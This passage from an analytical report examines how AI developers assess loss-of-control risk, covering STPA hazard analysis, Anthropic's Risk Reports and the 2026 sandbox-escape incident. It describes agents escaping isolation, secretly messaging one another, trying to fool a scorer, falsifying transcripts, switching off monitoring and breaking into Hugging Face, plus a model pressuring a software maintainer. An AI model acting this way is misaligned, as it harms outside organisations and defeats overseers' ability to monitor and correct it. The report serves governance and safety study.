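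This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sean Fillingham worked on both papers and STPA requires analysts to ask what happens if an order comes too late. The differences may be more informative. Carlucci and colleagues list nothing for an action that ends too soon, while Barrett and colleagues describe staff putting the agent back into use because they wrongly believe it is safe. A company that relied on only one of the analyses could miss that problem, so it would help to have two people fill in the table separately and then compare answers.

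Neither team claims to have found every hazard. Barrett and colleagues also don't claim their framework is the best one, and they leave open whether it would work for AI far more capable than people. They point out that the analysis could still be useful if it showed that nobody could control a proposed system, because the company would then have a reason not to build it.

There is some evidence that STPA helps with conventional software. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who used it scored on average 12% higher on effectiveness than people who used failure-mode tables, and 21% higher than people who used fault trees. They also took 22 minutes longer than the failure-mode group. Koessler and Schuett report that experts still dispute how much STPA adds to older methods, and that it may find different causes rather than more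 causes.

Completeness is harder to test. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that the direct way is to compare the causes analysts predicted with the hazards people report over a system's lifetime. Researchers more often compare one method with another, which can't reveal a hazard that both methods missed. An AI company could make the direct comparison for its own agents by keeping its list of predicted causes and checking it after each incident or near miss.

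Applying STPA need not take enormous effort. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google estimated in hindsight that knowing about them earlier would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents. The project had nothing to do with loss of control.

For an AI company, Mylius proposes a similarly small trial. One or two people would choose a single threat model, spend a few weeks learning the method, and interview colleagues who know how the system works. They would then compare the hazards they find with the company's existing list and record the hours spent. Most of this work happens outside meetings. A workshop is useful for agreeing on the losses, correcting the diagram and assigning owners, because people from different departments need to do those tasks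 together. Answering four questions for every order in the diagram is slow, but one analyst can do it alone.

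## How does a developer conclude that the risk is low enough?

After listing the hazards, a company still has to decide whether to keep using the model. There are no failure statistics to settle this, so Anthropic writes an argument based on claims about what its models can do, how they tend to behave and whether staff would notice a problem, and reaches a verdict such as "low". It publishes most of this reasoning in documents called Risk Reports, so outsiders can look for weak steps.

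### From a pilot to 186 pages

Anthropic's policy at the time required a formal case about misalignment for more capable models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) first wrote a practice version for Claude Opus 4, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They judged the risk to be very low, but not completely negligible.

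Anthropic called the document a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that the company had met a level of risk set in advance, whereas the document only describes the level found. This is candid, but it also means that the report has no threshold for deciding whether the risk is low enough.

An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot. Both saw evidence that the public version left out, and both accepted the pilot's conclusion but doubted some of the arguments for it. METR thought it unlikely but theoretically possible that Opus 4 was doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. The pilot also led Anthropic to revise its threat models and change its training to make models' written reasoning reflect more faithfully how they reach their answers.

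Anthropic's first full *Risk Report*, from February 2026, covers misalignment (which it calls sabotage), automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. According to the report, serious sabotage is very unlikely if models are unreliable at complex work and people check them closely. At the other extreme, if models do important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, serious sabotage becomes "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. A company that hands more work to its models therefore needs better evidence to keep concluding that the risk is low.

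Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed in April, and Anthropic's second *Risk Report* in August, at about 186 pages.

| Published | Main models | Verdict on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
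| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased model | Low |

### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must explain which threats it assesses and why, what it knows about its models' abilities and behaviour, how well its safeguards work, how much risk remains, and why the benefits justify that risk. It must also review safeguards that changed or lapsed, and decisions to use new models internally, since the last report.

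At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors.

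Normally, two executives make the decision, and the board and the trust learn of it afterward. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

This gives the chief executive a conflict of interest, because they are also responsible for the company's products and revenue. The EU code describes putting an executive with no responsibility for products in charge of the assessment. The chief executive and the scaling officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a policy that relies on making a "strong argument" and that the company can rewrite at any time ultimately depends on trust.

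At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. This provides one informal check, because managers would find it hard to publish a version their own staff knew to be misleading.

Some of the most important decisions come earlier, when Anthropic reviews a new model before using it widely inside the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz describes that review as much shorter and mostly discussion among key people. It is probably the closest thing to a risk workshop in Anthropic's published process. The evidence comes mainly from earlier versions of the model, because the final version is so new. For Model 2, Anthropic started with a limited deployment in places where it had better controls.

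Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should perhaps come before internal use, since that may be where the greatest danger lies. This seems right, given that Anthropic's own threshold for misalignment is mostly about models with extensive access inside AI companies. But an earlier review would delay that use, and staff would not yet have the evidence that comes from using the model.

### The argument in August

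Under the August definition, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object, for example because it is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The definition excludes honest mistakes.

Anthropic then considers eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, which fall into four types: interfering with safety research, passing problems on to future models, escaping the company's control, and undermining other AI developers or governments.

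It also divides misalignment by what the company knows about it. Known misalignment is bad behaviour that Anthropic has reason to expect from its models. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, appearing in so many situations that tests ought to catch it, or context-dependent, appearing so narrowly that tests could miss it. For each of these, the risk is a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

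The total is the sum of the three products. Anthropic rates the terms in words.

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, staff have seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Not rated separately | Low, allowing for the chance that it doesn't exist | Likely |

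To support the table, Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour, that its list of pathways is sufficient, and that the risk from misalignment someone deliberately built into a model is low.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition and doesn't help anyone measure its terms. But it does show which terms each conclusion depends on. For example, Anthropic is only modestly confident that its safeguards would stop a pervasively misaligned model, so its conclusion in that row depends almost entirely on the "very unlikely" estimate.

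Anthropic bases its assessment mostly on experience. Earlier Claude models showed no severe, pervasive misalignment, and when researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the misbehaviour was easy to notice. Anthropic also looked for problems in how it trained the current models, and tested their behaviour before and after release. This is decent evidence about a model slightly more capable than the last one, but much weaker evidence about a large jump in ability. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessment could be wrong if models change suddenly with scale.

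### The claim that supports most of the others

Much of the August argument is that Anthropic looked for serious misbehaviour in its models and didn't find any. This is reassuring only if the models can't hide it. Anthropic argues that they probably can't, because in tests they were poor at complex reasoning without writing it down, at keeping their intentions out of what they wrote, and at disguising their actions. It acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if the models could hide misbehaviour.

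Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model has a pervasive hidden flaw, a 10% chance that such a flaw would lead to a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. Multiplying these gives a 0.04% chance of catastrophe, or 1 in 2,500.

If the model is good at hiding misbehaviour, its clean test results are weaker evidence, and the chance of a flaw might be 10% instead of 1%. The safeguards might also fail 90% of the time, because they depend on noticing misbehaviour. The risk would then be 0.9%, more than 20 times as high, with the same estimate of harm. One wrong assumption can weaken two barriers that look separate in the formula.

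The case for the safeguards has the same weakness. Anthropic reasons that a model would need many attempts to cause most kinds of catastrophe, that some of those attempts would happen where the company monitors its agents, and that staff would spot at least one and respond. If a model makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 20 chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one is 92%. If the chance of detection is 1 in 500, that falls to about 10%. Both figures assume that the model can't time its attempts for when nobody is looking. Anthropic concedes that an AI with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring.

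Staff would also have to recognise the attempt as serious. Mowshowitz doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out, since Anthropic already detects some misaligned behaviour and tolerates it. He also asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice, when it learned only in a later review that some test runs had unintended internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for these runs missed some of them.

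*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentary on the security findings, describes an incident from the August report in which an agent outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. An innocent explanation is quite plausible, but the agent was still working on sensitive systems where the company's main argument about detection did not apply.

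Mowshowitz points out that "context-dependent" misalignment could describe a model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Such a model might do well in every assessment. Anthropic answers that awareness of being tested only partly undermines its assessments, but it acknowledges that its models may be more aware than it believes. It is sensibly less confident in ruling out context-dependent misalignment than pervasive misalignment, but Mowshowitz finds its argument about the context-dependent kind thin because it relies mostly on experience.

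Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment and included the result. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised the concern that the company's choices might be improving its models' scores on alignment tests more than their behaviour. An AI's review of the case for trusting it is not independent evidence, but it can still help find flaws because people can check each criticism themselves.

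### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk "low" in August as a precaution, although it maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, mainly a UK AI Security Institute test of Mythos 5 whose transcripts it had not yet reviewed.

This caution seems justified, because people should trust an argument less when something happens that it gave no reason to expect, even before they know which step was wrong. But the verdict no longer follows from the published claims, so a reader can't tell what would have changed it to "medium". Mowshowitz, who leans towards "medium", knows of no strict definition that separates the labels.

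He also finds Anthropic's ratings inconsistent, because it rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total that includes a low risk can't be very low. He is right if "low" means the same thing in both places, which is hard to check without numbers.

Later in August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems before, so they belong in the "known" row of the table, where it had rated the expected harm as low. Its detailed study of the UK transcripts, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out in October, ten weeks after the rating.

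Another of Anthropic's verdicts went wrong simply because a safeguard it relied on was off for some conversations. In February, the company rated the risk of people using its models to make known types of chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible, relying partly on filters that block dangerous requests. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that disabled them also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic searched the transcripts it still had and found no sign of worrying misuse, but still raised its February rating to "low".

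Debating the logic would not have caught this error, because it was in a fact that everyone took for granted. Before colleagues criticise an argument, it would be worth having someone confirm that each safeguard it relies on is switched on.

### What the argument leaves out

Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient and that the pathways it leaves out add little risk. Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that a company that lists eight dangers and explains how it handled each one has shown little about a ninth, because it built its defences with those eight in mind. He would give the list more weight if Anthropic had not specifically prepared for the eight dangers, as in a held-out test.

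Anthropic essentially defends its list of eight pathways by saying that it searched carefully and these are the most serious ones it found. An independent search would test whether the list is complete better than this account of its effort does. Suppose a second team, without seeing the list, came up with ten pathways, including four of Anthropic's eight. The second team would have found half of Anthropic's list. If it was equally good at finding the pathways Anthropic missed, its ten would be half of the total, which suggests about 20 altogether. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams would tend to think of the same obvious dangers.

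Mowshowitz's other main objection is that the argument leaves out harm that AI causes unintentionally. He cites events at OpenAI in which agents corrupted part of the training process as a side effect of pursuing something else.

This is partly unfair, because Anthropic's definition doesn't require a wish to do harm. If a model knowingly breaks into a computer only to finish its task, that counts as misalignment. The definition excludes carelessness and error. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic treats these as failures of ability that might lead to misalignment later, for example when a model carelessly starts other agents that then misbehave.

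The exclusion also appears to be new. The February report's description of sabotage included damage caused "inadvertently", and listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause. The coding agent from the first section, which just works faster than its reviewers, could have fitted that description but falls outside the August one. Anthropic takes the problem seriously enough to warn investors in its prospectus about models that work too fast for people to monitor. But its "low" rating for misalignment doesn't measure that risk, and a board member who read only the rating could easily think it did.

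### What outside reviewers can check

The policy sensibly requires outside reviewers to have expertise in dangerous AI abilities, no financial interest in Anthropic, and a reason to be candid. Anthropic consults its board when choosing them, and the trust must approve the choice. The trust can also demand a review, though Mowshowitz notes it didn't in August.

Much of the independent criticism so far concerns the risk from automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low, though the conclusion may still have been correct.

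Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic believed they had not. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

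The disagreement matters because the policy requires outside review when a report is heavily redacted and Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed that threshold. Anthropic's own judgement on a close call can therefore determine whether anyone else has to check its work.

The misalignment section got a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages from it, but it removed nothing and METR's conclusions stayed the same. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its claims support its conclusion about risk, but they can't discover an unmonitored agent that the company doesn't know about.

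METR had better terms for its November review. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended heavily on what was removed. Both reviews appeared at least two months after the report, too late to influence the decision they examined, though they could influence the next one.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A company can judge its risk acceptable because it thinks the risk is low, or because it thinks stopping would do little to reduce the danger from the industry as a whole. In the February report, Anthropic defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems.

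Suppose five similar developers each independently have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The absolute risk, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe that year, is 4.9%. If one developer closes, the chance falls to 3.9%, so that developer's marginal risk is about one percentage point.

The marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other models already pose, can be much smaller for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal can get the same help from any of five models, withdrawing one changes almost nothing. But each company's model could cause a loss of control by itself, and a rival's dangerous model doesn't make it any safer. The fact that other developers are taking the same risk is therefore a weaker excuse for loss of control than for misuse.

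To justify continuing, the developer must also make a claim about how its rivals would react if it left. They might take over its customers, hurry more and lose access to its safety research. If the yearly risk from each of the remaining four rose from 1% to 1.3%, the total would be 5.1%, slightly higher than before the careful company left. The break-even point is 1.25%. A fairly small reaction could therefore mean that leaving increases the total risk, but a company with a lot of money at stake is poorly placed to estimate that reaction.

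Anthropic could call the industry-wide risk high and still proceed on the grounds that its own contribution is relatively small. Its policy commits it to acknowledging a significant absolute risk even in that case. If it relied even partly on this argument, its risk report would have to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. The report would also have to describe what the company had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

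Anthropic has not yet rated the risk from any of its four main threats above "low", so by its own account it hasn't needed to do any of this. In February, it reasoned that with risks this low, its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices workable for others and informing the world about AI.

Critics reject the idea that being at the frontier is a benefit to weigh against the risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement objecting that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI escaping human control, "yet races to build it first". Anthropic responds in its policy that less careful developers would set the pace if it alone stopped. Much of the dispute is about what competitors would do if a company withdrew, which neither side can observe unless a company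 does so.

### How much do OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish?

When Bowman and colleagues published the pilot in October 2025, they knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's governance frameworks set out general thresholds and procedures, but they don't use evidence about a particular model to reach a conclusion about loss of control.

The two companies' practices may differ less than their publications suggest. Full model reports under the EU code are confidential, so either company could have written a detailed argument that only the regulator has read. Anthropic attracts more detailed criticism partly because it publishes more. Despite his objections, Mowshowitz was grateful that it had disclosed problems it could have kept private.

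## Did the incidents of 2026 match the scenarios companies had prepared for?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's published policies already covered a model that escapes isolation and attacks somebody without human direction. They contained much less about hundreds of agents working together, or about agents that would escape and attack just to pass a test.

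OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. To measure its models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but agents running a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks kept looking for another way to pass. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

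OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for answers. Either way, they were trying to cheat. The agents could already produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

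Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. One hesitated until another agent sent it the word "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data.

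Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after they first got in.

METR's figures are approximate. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and mostly examined the period from 7 to 13 July. To read the enormous transcripts, it relied on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR reports that no undisclosed removal affected its conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's account of the damage to its own systems or the fixes OpenAI planned.

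### What the published scenarios covered

OpenAI came close to describing the escape in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. It warned that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services", and that the company might then be unable to track other risks. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. The table compares the incident with the dangerous capabilities and risks that OpenAI listed.

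| Feature of the incident | Did OpenAI list it in 2025? |
|---|---|
| Agents escape a sandbox | Yes |
| Agents carry out a cyberattack that no person directed | Yes |
| Agents attack OpenAI's own infrastructure | Yes |
| AI systems collude | Partly: a model might collude with the models that oversee it |
| Hundreds of agents pool their work across separate tests | No |
| Agents attack an outside company to pass a test | No |

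The fifth row matters because OpenAI's lists describe what "a model" can do. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A company that tests one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what a thousand copies could do together. The MIT-led study found that almost no large companies acknowledged multi-agent risks, so OpenAI's oversight was common.

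The agents' motive also fits poorly with the sabotage of future models that worries Anthropic, because they were pursuing a narrow task much too far. For a risk team, this is in some ways worse, since proving that a model has no secret long-term goals would not have prevented the attack. But the cause is easier to work on, and OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help.

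The agents also did not need to be good at hiding. OpenAI's governance framework sorts models into tiers partly by how well they can evade detection, but earlier activity by its agents was heavy enough to knock out an internal software service on 4 July. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The agents did look for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI mostly missed activity that was not hidden.

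These agents probably wouldn't have met Anthropic's threshold for misalignment either, because nobody relied on them and they got their access by breaking in.

One hazard in the systems analysis by Carlucci and colleagues fits much better: safeguards too weak for a model's abilities or independence. It applies whether the agents were plotting or just cheating, because it doesn't depend on their motives. Participants in a workshop that started from this hazard would have had good reason to ask which tests were running without monitors.

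Workshop participants would also have needed to ask who is told about strange behaviour. An internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the messages or understand their importance. Their fix for the outage happened to erase the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI had decided in 2025 to give safety drills a lower priority. A drill might have shown that such warnings weren't reaching leaders, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

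### Was it a loss of control?

The incident proves that AI agents can harm outsiders through actions that nobody ordered. OpenAI's staff stopped the test runs and quarantined the main model's weights once they understood what was happening, so the incident does not show that people can permanently lose control of such agents.

Whether the incident was a temporary loss of control depends on the definition. The international report led by Bengio requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, which wasn't the case here. Under the definition used by Carlucci and colleagues, the incident qualifies if the harm was serious, because nobody stopped the agents in time. The EU wording is harder to apply because OpenAI's staff could shut the agents down throughout, but for more than a week didn't know that they needed to. On Apollo Research's scale, this was probably a Deviation,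 the mildest degree, since the economic damage is very unlikely to have reached $1.4 billion.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that models can now "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". This wording leaves open whether one has already happened. However, according to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. A company can't give a regulator a reliable count of loss-of-control incidents unless it has defined the term in advance.

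The incident is also weak evidence about AI products in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. The danger was greater in research, where the company had turned those protections off.

### Did the models reach the "Critical" threshold?

Within days of the disclosure, critics argued that OpenAI's own policy required it to stop developing the models involved. The policy has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

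- It can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.)
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies only a general goal.

OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

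Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes several people who thought the models had met the criteria. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that "it looks awfully like" the internal model did. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed that it did on "a plain reading", but pointed out that the flaws the agents used might not cover "all severity levels".

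OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, OpenAI named a newer model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical. Astra took no part in the incident. This implies that the research model that led the attack was not designated Critical, but neither announcement discusses that model's rating.

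Johnson's doubt seems right for the first condition, because breaking into a few companies doesn't show an ability to break into many critical systems. The critics have a better case on the second condition, because nobody gave the agents even the general goal of attacking Hugging Face, and they used several previously unknown flaws to do it. OpenAI could reply that the target wasn't "hardened", since the agents used passwords or keys that people had left exposed online, or that 700 cooperating agents are not "a model". The second reply would be technically fair, but it would expose a serious gap in the policy, because an attacker or a careless lab can always run more copies. OpenAI could settle much of this dispute by publishing its assessment of the research model.

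The Critical label also required less of a halt than its wording suggests. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). The policy allows this, since development has to stop only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, though the company itself decides when they are adequate.

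In February, safety experts had complained that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model at the High level, without the required protections against misalignment. OpenAI answered that these protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Johnson told Nolan that OpenAI could no longer make that argument, because agents had since worked on an attack for days.

### What OpenAI changed

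The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The claim that OpenAI abolished the team is therefore doubtful, but the team lost its leader within weeks of the company's worst known safety failure. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also left.

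The pause in training is better documented. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. As of 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

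OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because the activity stops when staff are unsure. But monitoring takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models.

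OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also tested models on a version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks that included tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after studying what had gone wrong, and the next incident may look different. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

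The status of the new Preparedness Framework is less clear. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. In September, OpenAI still judged Astra by the old thresholds. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. Its outline has a section on incident response and disclosure but none on capability thresholds, so it looks more like a companion to the framework than a replacement.

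A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives some details of that statement. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitors detect one. In research, it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff may spend half an hour deciding whether to give that order, so the decision can now take much longer than the cutoff.

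Outside researchers are also getting more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had proposed something similar, with companies logging all such incidents and having independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations.

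### Incidents at other organisations

The Hugging Face attack was the largest known incident of this kind, but not the only one. The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, it reported that a different unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic reviewed its past test runs and found that some had unintended internet access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which models accessed real organisations during tests.

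In another July test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

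This counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought it was in a simulation. It also resembles the Hugging Face case, where agents described their actions as unauthorised and carried on. Training a model to recognise harm is evidently not enough to stop it causing harm. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much their behaviour has improved.

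It is hard to say how common such incidents are. METR documented dozens more across the major AI companies in a separate report, but a company that finds nothing may have looked less carefully than one that publishes a failure. California's AI safety law does not require companies to report every incident. KQED reports that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about the attack because nobody was killed or injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes this kind of safety test. The exclusion makes sense for a model that misbehaves inside a test, but these agents had left the test and entered another company's systems.

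### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November, under the state's older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Fifteen states had formed a coalition to demand answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it allegedly acknowledged to investigators.

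The suit asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total would be about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, if a court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, but it could be enormous if the court counted every misled user. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices and change how it operates, which could matter more than the penalties.

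OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent investigation and the company's stronger safeguards. The case is less than three weeks old, and the suit's claims are still allegations.

Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own documents partly support him. The company wrote in a 2025 policy that a model might bypass its sandboxes, and its staff saw agents reach the internet in May. The cooperation between agents was harder to foresee from the policy alone, but the same staff had seen signs of that too.

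If a written scenario can later help show that a company foresaw an accident, a cautious lawyer may want the risk workshop to write down fewer scenarios. A court could reduce this incentive by giving companies credit for identifying a danger and acting on it, and by refusing to be more lenient when a company's risk register omits a danger that anyone could have foreseen.

### What directors elsewhere could ask

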